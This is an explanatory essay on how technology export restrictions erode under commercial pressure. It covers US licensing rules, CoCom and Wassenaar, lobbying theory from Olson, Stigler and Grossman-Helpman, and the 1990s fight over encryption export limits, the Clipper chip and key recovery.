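# Commercial demand and the erosion of technology restrictions

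## How governments restrict technology, and how restrictions come to an end

An export control is a rule that prohibits sending certain goods, software or know-how to some foreign buyers without a government license. States have used such rules for centuries. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the 1700s, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to evade the ban. The modern American system began in 1940, when Congress gave the president power over exports of military equipment. The Export Control Act of 1949 extended controls into peacetime and gave the system its lasting shape, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2021).

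Companies that want to sell abroad have pushed against export controls for decades, and many of the controls have since been removed or narrowed, including those on encryption software, personal computers and commercial satellite images. Governments have also ended other kinds of restriction, such as deliberately making the civilian GPS signal less accurate. People often attribute these changes to the size of the civilian market. Judging that explanation requires knowing what a restriction consists of and what it means for one to end.

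### Dual-use products and the license

A dual-use product is one with both civilian and military uses. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, give the Boeing 707 as an example. Airlines flew it through the 1960s and 1970s, while Western air forces used military versions of it as cargo planes, tankers and intelligence aircraft. The US government let Boeing export the airliner anyway, as a business necessity. Trucks, clothing and photocopiers are milder cases of the same problem. Armies need all of them, and a government that blocked every export useful to an unfriendly army would have little foreign trade left.

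Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the American government may use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy. It may use them only as far as necessary to serve foreign policy or to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of other countries, to the detriment of American security.

A license is the government's permission for an export. For dual-use goods, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, which was called the Bureau of Export Administration in the 1990s. BIS has nine days to decide, return the application, or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Those departments then have thirty days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up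 through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. An American company that shares know-how with a foreign engineer inside the United States is also considered to be exporting it. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people who need a license even for goods that others can buy without one.

Few American exports need a license. According to the Congressional Research Service, products on the dual-use list made up 13.7 percent of exports by value in 2019, but only 0.4 percent of exports, worth $6.3 billion, required a license, since many destinations don't need one. BIS reviewed about 33,000 applications for physical goods that year. It approved 85 percent, denied just over 1 percent, and returned nearly all the rest because they were incomplete or the sale needed no license. The denial rate is a poor measure of how much trade the controls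 prevent, because exporters who expect a refusal have little reason to apply.

Delay can hurt a seller as much as refusal. *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a pamphlet from about 1990 by the economics columnist Kuttner, cites a National Academy of Sciences finding that the average export license application took 54 days, compared with two or three at Japan's trade ministry. American officials turned down only 1 or 2 percent of applications, but customers often cancelled their orders while they waited.

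### Two lists

The United States keeps two lists of controlled products. The Munitions List covers military items, which the State Department licenses under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Control List covers mainly dual-use items, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The choice of list matters because State Department officials consider only how a sale would affect national security, while Commerce officials also consider trade and foreign policy. In *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, Lamb (2005) gives this difference as the reason manufacturers have generally preferred to deal with Commerce.

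The procedures differ as well. State requires a license for nearly everything on its list, with narrow exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, while a Commerce license may depend on the destination, the buyer and the use. Diffie and Landau point out that a munitions license must name the actual customer, which a company that sells through layers of resellers often cannot do. The munitions law also makes no allowance for foreign availability, so State can refuse a sale even when the buyer will get the same thing elsewhere. A foreign company that builds even one ITAR component of any value into its product needs State's approval to send that product on to another country. For most Commerce items, the requirement applies only when controlled American content exceeds 25 percent.

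A move from State's list to Commerce's counts as a loosening even where some license requirement remains. The Obama administration moved many parts and components it judged not to be sensitive. Between 2010 and 2018, State's yearly caseload fell by 56 percent and that of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security rose by 55 percent, while the combined total dropped from 104,133 applications to 71,294. Some products gained little, since most of the former munitions items still need a license for every country but Canada unless an exception applies. Congress can undo a transfer, as it did with communications satellites in the late 1990s.

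### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

One country's controls do little if its allies sell the same goods. In 1949 the United States and its main European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. It grew to seventeen members, most of them in NATO, plus Japan and Australia. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes it as an informal body that worked largely out of public view, but its members could block one another's exports. American controls stayed stricter than the common ones, and American companies complained that they were losing business to European and Japanese competitors.

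With the Cold War over, CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to disband it, and it closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 participants, including Russia. They have agreed to control a common list of military and dual-use items, but under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), each state has "sole responsibility" for deciding whether to allow an export. For the more sensitive items, a state that approves a sale that another participant has refused in the past three years must tell the rest within 60 days, but it doesn't have to cancel the sale.

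The participants change the lists only by consensus, so any one of them can stop an addition. Russia has blocked controls on emerging technologies since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026). SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the European Union and a growing number of states have responded with their own controls outside the arrangement. A government that wants to restrict something new now has to persuade its allies separately or act alone.

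### Foreign availability and performance thresholds

A government that restricts a technology alone soon runs into foreign availability, which means that buyers can get a comparable product from sellers the restriction does not reach. Exporters then lose sales, and buyers still get the technology. Congress has told officials since 1969 to consider foreign availability. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a 1988 amendment barred national security controls that only the United States imposed on items available abroad.

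The *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets four conditions for finding that a restricted item is available abroad. The country in question must be able to obtain the item, and the source must be outside the United States. The supply must be large enough to make the control ineffective, which for a hostile country means enough to meet its military needs. The item must also be of comparable quality in, for example, function, performance and service life. A company can submit evidence, such as foreign catalogues, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within four months. If the Secretary finds that the item is available, the license requirement is removed or the company receives the license that BIS had refused. The president can override the finding on security grounds but must then try to end the foreign supply through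 negotiation. The rules were still in force in June 2026, but the procedure appears to have had little recent use, since the countries it treats as adversaries include Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

The quality condition has caused trouble from the beginning. At a 1969 House hearing quoted by the Congressional Research Service, a critic of the system complained that officials would deny a license because the American product was distinctly better than its foreign rival. Companies replied that customers came to them for exactly that difference, and that they would lose the market for good if they waited until foreign firms had closed the gap.

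Many products have no feature that officials can identify as military, so officials set a performance threshold, a figure such as a computing speed or encryption key length above which a product needs a license. Diffie and Landau compare the method to sorting guns by caliber, since small arms have civilian uses and artillery does not. It works where armed forces really do need the higher figure. It failed for encryption, they argue, because a system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer looks no different from one that can protect a top-secret message. A threshold also stays fixed while products improve. Kuttner observed that his thirteen-year-old daughter did her schoolwork on a kind of machine that the military would have kept strictly secret twenty years earlier. He wanted the government to index its thresholds and give them expiry dates, so that products would drop off the list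 as they became widely available.

### How a restriction dissolves

Repeal is the most obvious way for a restriction to end, and perhaps the least informative. Officials can also keep a rule but raise its threshold so that it covers fewer products. They can write a license exception, which lets a company ship without applying for a license if the sale meets stated conditions, such as the buyer being in an allied country. Or they can move the product from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List.

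Governments can also stop applying a restriction without changing its text. BIS suspended a rule that extended controls on certain listed companies to their affiliates for one year, until November 9, 2026, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a University of Liège bulletin. The effect is much the same when an office lacks the staff or the will to check shipments, but nobody announces it or sets a date.

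A restriction can also become irrelevant while it is still enforced, because buyers go to another seller or find a workaround. Kuttner thought that many American controls had reached this point by 1990, and that refusing a license only took business away from American producers.

Suppose a company develops a vibration sensor to help a navy hear submarines. The sensor is on the Munitions List, so each foreign sale needs its own State Department license, and the company sells 2,000 a year. Then factory owners find that the sensor can detect a worn bearing before a machine breaks down, and they want two million. The company persuades the government to move the sensor to the Commerce list, where only sensors above a sensitivity of 100 need a license. Five years later ordinary factory sensors reach 100, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raises the threshold to 400. An exception for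 allied countries follows. Meanwhile a foreign manufacturer has begun selling a sensor rated at 500 to any buyer, and customers in the countries still under control buy that one. BIS stops checking shipments, and some years later an official removes the entry from the list. By then the repeal changes nothing, so a historian who used it to date the end of the restriction would be years late and might wrongly credit the official.

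### The claim about civilian sales, and its rivals

The claim to test is that restrictions on a technology do not last when its civilian sales far exceed its military sales. Kuttner made an early version of this argument. He said the American system rested on assumptions that were roughly true in 1949: the United States led in most advanced technology, exports mattered little to its economy, military technology was esoteric, and know-how would stay where it was. High technology had since become an ordinary commodity, and he called attempts to control its spread increasingly futile. Diffie and Landau also point to the growth of foreign markets. An export ban cost an American company little in 1950 because it had few foreign customers. By the end of the century, the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad.

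Commercial demand could weaken a restriction in two ways. It gives companies a reason to lobby the government to loosen the restriction, and it draws in foreign manufacturers, who can make the restriction pointless even if no one lobbies. A government has much less control over foreign manufacturers than over whether it gives in to lobbying.

Whether a technology restriction has lasted depends on how lasting is defined. If every increase in a control threshold counts as an ending, hardly any restriction has lasted, and if only repeal counts, some have lasted even though they no longer restrict anyone. A fairer test is whether the buyers the government meant to exclude can now get the product at the quality that originally worried the government.

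A restriction may end for reasons other than commercial demand, such as a court striking it down. This should be rare for export controls, because Congress exempted licensing from the usual procedures for federal regulation and, by Kuttner's account, from judicial review. The most likely basis for a successful challenge is freedom of speech, since a program is also a text. When MIT Press printed the source code of an encryption program as a book, the government did not contest its right to do so.

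Controls aimed at the Soviet bloc lost their target between 1989 and 1991, just as personal computers were spreading, so dates alone will seldom separate the effect of commercial demand from that of the end of the Cold War. Kuttner counted allied governments, Congress, industry and the new international situation among the pressures on the first Bush administration when it agreed to loosen controls in June 1990. Congress had already passed more liberal export laws in 1969 and 1979, partly because companies complained about European and Japanese competition, though relations with Moscow were also beginning to thaw in 1969.

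A restriction can fail because it is technically impossible to enforce, even when no foreign seller offers the same product. Customs officers can stop a shipment of machine tools, though a foreign seller may then replace it, but they have no shipment to stop when people copy a program over a network. A restriction on such a program could fail even if hardly anyone wanted to buy it.

Finally, the armed forces may change their minds. In April 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed a single control list and a single licensing agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. But the Pentagon buys from the companies that the controls hold back, and Kuttner had already noted that it relied on a healthy commercial industry. Commercial growth can therefore lead the military to change its mind, in which case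 the two explanations are hard to distinguish. The most informative cases are those in which defense officials objected and lost. In 1989, for example, the government moved 286-level personal computers, by then ordinary office machines, to a looser license over the Pentagon's strenuous objections.

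## Why exporters tend to out-organize the public a restriction protects

An export control costs a few companies a lot of money and makes everyone else slightly safer. The public's total stake may be larger, but it is spread so thinly that few people will write to Congress about it, while the companies will hire lobbyists. This imbalance alone would end most restrictions on commercially valuable products, but some have lasted for decades, partly because some government departments lobby to keep them.

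### Why large groups stay unorganized

Many political scientists of the mid-twentieth century assumed that people who share an interest will band together to defend it. David Truman, one of the most influential, argued that a lobby that asked for too much would provoke the people it harmed into forming their own. If manufacturers won an excessive tariff, for example, consumers would organize against it, and fear of this would keep the manufacturers' demands moderate.

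Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that self-interested people will not necessarily act on an interest they share. A consumer who gives up a week to fight a tariff gets only a tiny share of the benefit if the tariff falls, and she would get the same share if she had stayed at home. Her week is also very unlikely to decide the matter. Olson concluded that a large group will not act on its common interest, even when every member agrees on it, unless somebody compels the members to contribute or offers them something separate for joining. The American Farm Bureau, for instance, grew because its members got priority for technical advice from county agents paid partly by the government.

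Olson also put the argument as a formula. Let V be the value of a benefit to the whole group, F the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C the cost of obtaining it. A member will pay the whole cost if F × V is greater than C. In an industry of three equal companies, F is a third. In a country of 330 million people, it is about three billionths, so almost no benefit is large enough for one citizen to pay for it alone.

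Small groups often act, but less than would be best for them. Each member keeps paying only while its share of the gain exceeds the cost. Once the member with the largest share has bought all it wants, the others benefit for free and have no reason to add more. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Mancur Olson thought group size explained why business has so much influence in a democracy despite having so few votes. Most industries contain few enough companies to organize voluntarily. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A large company with its own stake doesn't need an association, as Nvidia's lobbying over limits on its AI chips illustrates. Such a company can hire the lawyers, former officials and retired members of Congress who sell their help in Washington.

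### An example with invented numbers

Suppose one company makes a product it may not sell abroad, and the ban costs it $5 billion a year. Raising the chance of repeal by one percentage point is then worth $50 million a year to the company. Suppose also that the ban makes the country safer by an amount worth $6.6 billion a year, or $20 for each of 330 million people. The same one-point rise then costs each person 20 cents a year.

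The 20-cent losses add up to $66 million a year, against $50 million in profits for the company, so repeal would leave the country $16 million a year worse off.

Suppose lobbying costs $10 million for the first point of probability, $20 million for the second, $30 million for the third and so on, because the officials who are easiest to persuade come first. If the company counts only one year's gain, it will buy five points for a total of $150 million, since the sixth would cost $60 million and bring in only $50 million. If the public could act as one person, it would buy six points in the other direction for $210 million, or about 64 cents per person. But one person who gives a dollar to the campaign moves the probability by one ten-millionth of a point, which is worth about two millionths of a cent to that person.

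Even if the ban's security benefit were a hundred times larger, a point would be worth only $20 to each citizen, and the cheapest point would still cost $10 million.

Dividing up the industry changes much more. If ten equal companies shared the $5 billion loss, a point would be worth $5 million to each, and none of them would pay $10 million for it alone. They could still agree to pay $1 million apiece, because ten companies can meet and notice which of them has not paid. If one company bore 60 percent of the loss, a point would be worth $30 million to it. It would buy three points for $60 million, rather than the five worth buying for the industry as a whole, and its smaller rivals would benefit without paying.

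### What politicians weigh

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) offers an explanation for why politicians would give the company in the example what it wants. It treats a political party as a seller that needs votes and resources, both of which an industry can supply. A legislator who refuses favors to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, who will work to elect someone more obliging. The voters who gained from those refusals will mostly never hear of them, because learning about any one issue takes more time and effort than the issue is worth to a voter. Stigler therefore expected politics to respond to strong preferences, including many held by minorities, and to ignore weak ones, even when a majority held them.

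Stigler also made a much bolder claim, that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which raised what buyers paid by $5 billion or more a year. The government defended the quota as a way to secure oil supplies in case of war. He answered that a tariff would have done the same job more economically, with the profits going to the treasury.

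Export controls fit badly with Stigler's claim that regulation generally benefits the industry it covers, because governments impose them on companies that would rather sell. Stigler accepted that some regulations burden their industry, but he considered them exceptional. His account therefore explains the pressure to remove an export control better than it explains why the control exists.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s railroads wanted states to limit the weight of trucks, which were taking their short-haul freight. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the railroads' average haul was longer, so that trucks threatened them less, and where the roads were better. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He then used the size of each of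 eleven occupations and its concentration in cities to try to predict when states began to license it. Only nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. When ProMarket, an online magazine from Stigler's university, reassessed the article fifty years later, its reviewer listed five core weaknesses, the first of which was overclaiming.

A later model makes the politician's choice explicit. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1994, considered industries that offer campaign contributions in return for favorable trade policy. In its simplest form, the politicians choose the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

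G = C + aW

G is the politicians' satisfaction, and C is the total they collect from all the lobbies. W is the total welfare of voters, including the people who own the lobbying companies. The weight politicians put on a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions is *a*. If *a* is zero, contributions alone determine policy, and if it is very large, they hardly matter. Each lobby decides how much to give for each policy the politicians might choose, taking into account the other lobbies' offers.

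In the invented example, repeal lowers W by $1.6 billion. If *a* is 1, politicians will repeal the ban for any contribution above $1.6 billion, which the company would pay to gain $5 billion. If *a* is 50, they would require more than $80 billion. The company would gain from paying for repeal only if *a* is below about 3.1.

Goldberg and Maggi (1997) estimated this weight in *Protection for Sale* by comparing the model with the protection that American industries received against imports in 1983. The pattern fitted the model's basic predictions, but they estimated that the government valued welfare between 50 and 88 times as highly as contributions. At a weight of 50, a company with $5 billion at stake could buy only a policy that cost the country less than $100 million on balance, so contributions would rarely decide a case unless it was close.

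That estimate may not mean much. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) simulated a simpler world in which governments protect organized industries when imports surge, and nobody buys protection. The standard test still produced estimates that seemed to support Grossman and Helpman. Other critics think contributions mainly buy meetings with politicians, in which case the dollar amounts would be a poor measure of influence.

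The formula leaves out a lobbyist's ability to change the politician's estimate of W. In the example, the company doesn't need to outbid the public's $6.6 billion if it can convince officials that the ban is worth only $4 billion. An argument from foreign availability works this way. Such an argument may be correct, so successful lobbying doesn't prove that an industry has bought a bad policy.

### How thin the evidence on export controls is

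All of these estimates concern protection against imports. Researchers have no established figure for how far a given amount of lobbying shifts a performance threshold or a license decision in export controls. American lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not the outcome it wanted or how much it spent on each subject. BIS generally keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders cannot match a company's lobbying with its licenses. Companies may also spend most when they expect the government to loosen a rule anyway, which would make lobbying look more effective than it is.

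Exporters also have an easier time documenting their side of the argument, because they can count lost orders, while the benefit of a control consists largely of weapons that somebody didn't build. Late in the Clinton presidency, Erik Wemple noted in Washington Monthly that security officials had trouble documenting any harm from looser controls, while the industry had figures ready. According to the American Electronics Association, high-technology exports had grown from $97 billion in 1993 to $181 billion in 1999. Wemple, who favored decontrol, admitted that hawks and lobbyists had argued for years over how much of this sort of growth came from the looser rules. The world was also buying far more computers in those years, and the two causes can't be separated using the export totals.

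### The organized defenders of restriction

Olson expected business to lose some fights. A single industry has an advantage when it is the only organized party to a question, such as the wording of a tariff. On questions that divide the whole country, it faces other organized groups, and business as a whole is too large a group to organize well. The National Association of Manufacturers got about half its money from roughly 5 percent of its members, and some politicians thought its support would doom a cause.

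The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted theories like Stigler's and sent his students to study regulatory agencies in the late 1970s, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on *The Politics of Regulation*, the resulting 1980 book. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Client politics covers policies that benefit a few at the expense of many, such as a tax loophole. Entrepreneurial politics covers policies that benefit many at the expense of a few, and Wilson called it that because somebody has to make it their business to rouse the many. In interest-group politics, both the gains and the losses fall on small groups, as in the contest between railroads and truckers. Majoritarian politics covers policies like Social Security, where nearly everyone pays and nearly everyone benefits.

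In this scheme, imposing an export control is entrepreneurial politics and lifting one is client politics. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter written for students of political analysis, keeps Wilson's names but sorts policies by whether each side is organized, because politics itself can change who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Under this sorting, an attempt to lift an export control often becomes interest-group politics, because the control benefits everyone but its defenders include the Defense Department, which has a budget and a permanent staff.

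Olson's argument helps explain how a diffuse public came to have such a defender. He said that large groups act when somebody compels their members to contribute, and taxation does that. Citizens who would never donate to a campaign for export controls pay officials through their taxes to argue for those controls full time. By Wemple's account, the Defense Department reviewed nearly every application to export strategic goods. It once asked for assurances that computers bound for a Brazilian chocolate factory would not be used for nuclear weapons work. Ordinary citizens would not pay for that much scrutiny themselves, and perhaps would not want it.

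An agency's interests differ from the public's, however. Officials can expect blame for approving a sale that later arms an enemy, but few people notice when they refuse a harmless one. Agencies also protect their authority. When the government began moving satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department in the late 1980s and early 1990s, State's export officials responded by enforcing increasingly burdensome rules more strictly. According to Lamb, they could make an export to China slow and expensive if even one component remained under their control.

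Lamb found that satellite makers put up little opposition because their parent companies depended on defense contracts and had reason not to quarrel with the government. There were few satellite makers and each had a lot at stake, which should have helped them win, but their opponents in Washington, who wanted less trade with China, cared more about the issue. In Olson's terms, the cost of lobbying included the risk to the companies' defense business as well as the lobbyists' fees.

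### Hawks, "run faster" and the president

Security officials do not all agree about export restrictions. Hugo Meijer's *Trading with the Enemy* (2016) describes two coalitions in the American debate over exports to China, both of which included people whose first concern was national security. The "control hawks" wanted to hold China back by denying it technology. The "run faster" coalition thought that denial was failing, and that the United States would stay ahead by keeping its industry profitable and innovating more quickly.

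William Perry, Clinton's defense secretary, supported looser controls. Wemple reports that Perry and his deputies infuriated mid-level Pentagon staff who had spent their careers resisting such changes. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that the Pentagon needed the high-technology industry more than the industry needed the Pentagon. He argued that the Pentagon had to let the companies export if it wanted them to stay healthy. This view helped exporters a great deal because officials could cite security as a reason to grant what the industry wanted.

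Presidents have had considerable freedom to choose between the two camps. William Long's *U.S. Export Control Policy* (1989) is subtitled *Executive Autonomy versus Congressional Reform*, and Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom, also treats the government as having aims of its own. Clinton promised Silicon Valley in his 1992 campaign to ease its licensing burden, and as president he raised the limit for computers over the objections of many in Congress and the Pentagon. Exporters had pressed for the change under his predecessors too. Changes of president therefore partly test the theory, because policy can change while the companies' stake stays much the same.

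The public can also influence policy without organizing. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* notes that politicians will look after an unorganized group if they think its members may become angry enough to vote on the issue, and if those voters can trace the harm to a particular decision. Looser export controls seldom meet either condition, because voters cannot see a foreign missile becoming more accurate and would not know which license to blame. Accusations against a named company are much easier to follow. In the late 1990s, such accusations about American satellite makers and Chinese rockets helped Congress reverse a loosening of controls that the industry had won.

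## Encryption: foreign products and workarounds emptied the export limits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For decades almost all the buyers were governments and armies, so the United States put encryption products on the Munitions List beside weapons. Once computers began to exchange data over telephone lines, banks and other companies needed encryption too. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had developed, for its own unclassified data, and many businesses used it too. Export approval still depended largely on advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and could read fewer of them if they were well encrypted.

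In 1992 the U.S. government gave quick export approval only to encryption that an ordinary personal computer could break. By 2000 it let American companies sell encryption of any strength to nearly every private buyer abroad.

### What a longer key is worth

Officials and exporters argued mostly about key length. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, and an eavesdropper with no better method can try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so finding a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or about 65,000, times as much work as finding a 40-bit key. Finding a 128-bit key takes 2^72 times as much work as finding a 56-bit key.

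Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. Early in 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke 56-bit DES in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to the technology reporter Rachel Chalmers. The other times in the table are calculated from those two.

| Key length | Possible keys | On a 1992 personal computer | At the speed of the 1999 attack |
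|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | about a month | about 1 second |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | about 5,500 years | about 22 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years | about 10^19 years |

If computers double in speed every eighteen months, lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits adds 24 years of safety, and lengthening it from 56 to 128 adds another 108. Very strong systems seemed no more expensive to build or run than weak ones, so customers saw no reason to settle for less security, and by the late 1990s many expected 128-bit keys.

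### Forty bits abroad, and often at home

The 1992 limit came from a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two RSA methods, with keys of 40 bits or fewer, would get quick export approval. The State Department also allowed the export of some DES software to banks and American-controlled foreign subsidiaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

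Neither side can have liked the deal much. A month's protection is too little for a company's product plans, let alone its personnel records. The NSA's equipment has only a fraction of a second to identify which intercepted messages are worth recording, and the agency worried that even weak encryption would make this much harder if enough people used it.

No law restricted encryption inside the United States, but the export limit weakened it there too. A company with customers on both sides of the border could make a strong edition for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, as Netscape and Microsoft did with their web browsers. But two editions cost more to make than one, they had to work together, and the strong one showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Jarvis and Martin observe in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that manufacturers often made only the weak edition.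 Diffie and Landau, who both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, argue that the government came to value the export limit at least as much for its effect at home as for its effect abroad.

### The Clipper chip and key recovery

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. No company of its size had offered one before, and officials feared a mass market in telephones that the police could not tap. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with an 80-bit key, far stronger than DES. Under an arrangement officials called key escrow, the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between federal agencies, and investigators with a court order could obtain it and listen to the calls. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the time, recalled that Vice President Al Gore thought key escrow was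 an elegant solution to a problem that otherwise offered only unsatisfying compromises.

Nearly all the written comments the government received opposed the plan, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The government still adopted the chip as a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T put it in its telephone, but few other companies wanted it. Foreign customers had even less reason than Americans to buy a telephone whose key the American government held.

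Officials then used export licenses to try to win over the software companies. Under the policy of October 1996, a company could export encryption of any length if its product had key recovery, in which an outside agent held a spare key that the police could demand. A company without such a product could export 56-bit encryption for two years if it promised to develop one. A few firms that sold key-recovery products stood to gain, but most of the industry disliked the policy.

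The same policy moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, which would normally loosen controls. But State's licensing staff moved to Commerce too, and the Justice Department gained a vote on encryption exports. The rules on foreign availability did not apply, so an exporter still gained nothing by proving that a German company sold the same product.

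Key recovery also damaged the reputation of American products that did not have it. In September 1998 a federal advisory committee, with members from industry, universities and the police, reported that foreign governments and rival sellers were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The committee thought these governments and sellers had misread the policy, perhaps on purpose.

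In September 1998, before the two-year offer had run out, the government dropped its demand for key-recovery plans and let companies export 56-bit products under a license exception, as the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) announced. Insurers, medical users and online merchants in many countries could now buy products with longer keys, as banks already could, and American companies could send them to their own foreign subsidiaries. Four months later, a 56-bit key was cracked in less than a day.

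### Four ways around the limit

American export limits helped foreign companies sell their own encryption products. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in a Netscape or Microsoft browser. By 1998 it had half of the European market. Its software could also upgrade a customer's weak export browser to 128-bit encryption for the length of a session. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar add-on that sent the browser's traffic through a 128-bit program. American companies still supplied the browsers, but foreign companies sold the security software for them.

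The American companies PGP, RSA and Sun also bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so that they could ship from countries with looser rules. According to the trade paper Computerwoche, in late 1997 RSA formed a Japanese subsidiary not covered by American export rules, and Sun announced that it would sell a 128-bit product that a Moscow company had developed.

Printing code in books was the third route around the export limits. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in the field, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the rules allowed, and it soon spread around the world. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, in a typeface that a scanner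 could easily turn back into a working file. The government took no action against the book. When the engineer Phil Karn asked to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, officials allowed the book but refused a diskette holding the code printed in it.

The fourth route was to add the encryption abroad, so that none had to be exported. Loose international groups of programmers were writing operating systems and sharing the source code freely. An American could release such a system without encryption and a foreign volunteer could add it, which would have been much harder with a commercial product whose source code the company kept secret.

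### Counting foreign products

The industry needed evidence that the limit was failing, and in June 1999 it got a detailed survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated a database that a security company had kept from 1993 to 1997. They posted a call for information on nine newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They found 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. Of the 805, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 used methods with longer keys than DES, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

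Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied for looser controls, paid part of the study's cost, and two of the five authors worked for a company that sold security software. But anyone could check the study's list of products, and its central point does not depend on the exact total, since a foreign buyer needs only one good product.

The survey supports weaker conclusions than the industry drew from it. Some of the 149 additions turned up in three weeks of extra searching, so they may have existed earlier. The survey also counted products rather than sales, so it did not measure how widely they were used. In 1996, a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets, although customers sometimes preferred a foreign product that claimed to use DES, even when it was less secure than advertised. Both agencies ran the export controls,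 so they had reason to find little harm. The two studies are compatible, since by the late 1990s a buyer who cared about security could get strong encryption abroad, but most buyers used whatever came with their American software.

### What the limit cost

The industry's loss estimates are harder to trust. In January 1996 the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of thirteen large companies including IBM and AT&T, sponsored a forecast that American firms would lose up to $60 billion of the $200 billion in computer system sales expected in 2000, according to the S.F. Examiner's *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996). The Business Software Alliance, whose members included Microsoft, later released its own study of the cost of key escrow, according to Microsoft's *HighTech CEOs Release Studies on ECommerce and Encryption at BSA Forum*.

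The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, published a further estimate in April 1998. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) relays a newspaper account that put the loss at $35 billion or more over five years. The study's main author called it the first systematic calculation from outside the high-technology industry. The total included indirect losses, such as savings companies missed because they thought cheaper networks were insecure. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) reports that the study's top figure was $96 billion, or $140 billion with key escrow. On those figures, key escrow alone would cost about $9 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had put the cost to consumers at between $200 million and $2 billion.

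Lost sales also overstate what a control costs the country, because the engineers who would have made the lost exports can make something else. The cost is the lost gain from trade, which is usually a fraction of the lost sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* puts the direct cost of American export controls in general at $500 million to $14 billion. A loss of $60 billion in sales from the encryption limit alone is therefore an implausible measure of the limit's cost to the economy, though it may help explain why thirteen companies cared so much.

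### The coalition and the SAFE bill

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. The council's panel of sixteen included many former officials, and thirteen members received security clearances, so critics of the government expected it to endorse the controls. After eighteen months, the panel concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and was inevitable in the long run. It found that the export rules were holding back strong encryption at home and wanted DES to be easily exportable. It advised the government to relax the controls step by step but not to abolish them. Although some members came from industry, the panel's many former officials make its report better evidence against the limit than anything the industry paid for.

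The computer companies had allies that exporters usually lack. Civil liberties groups wanted private citizens to have strong encryption, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sponsored a lawsuit over it. Some of the public the controls were supposed to protect had organized on the exporters' side. The police and intelligence agencies argued that encryption would shield terrorists, drug dealers and child abusers.

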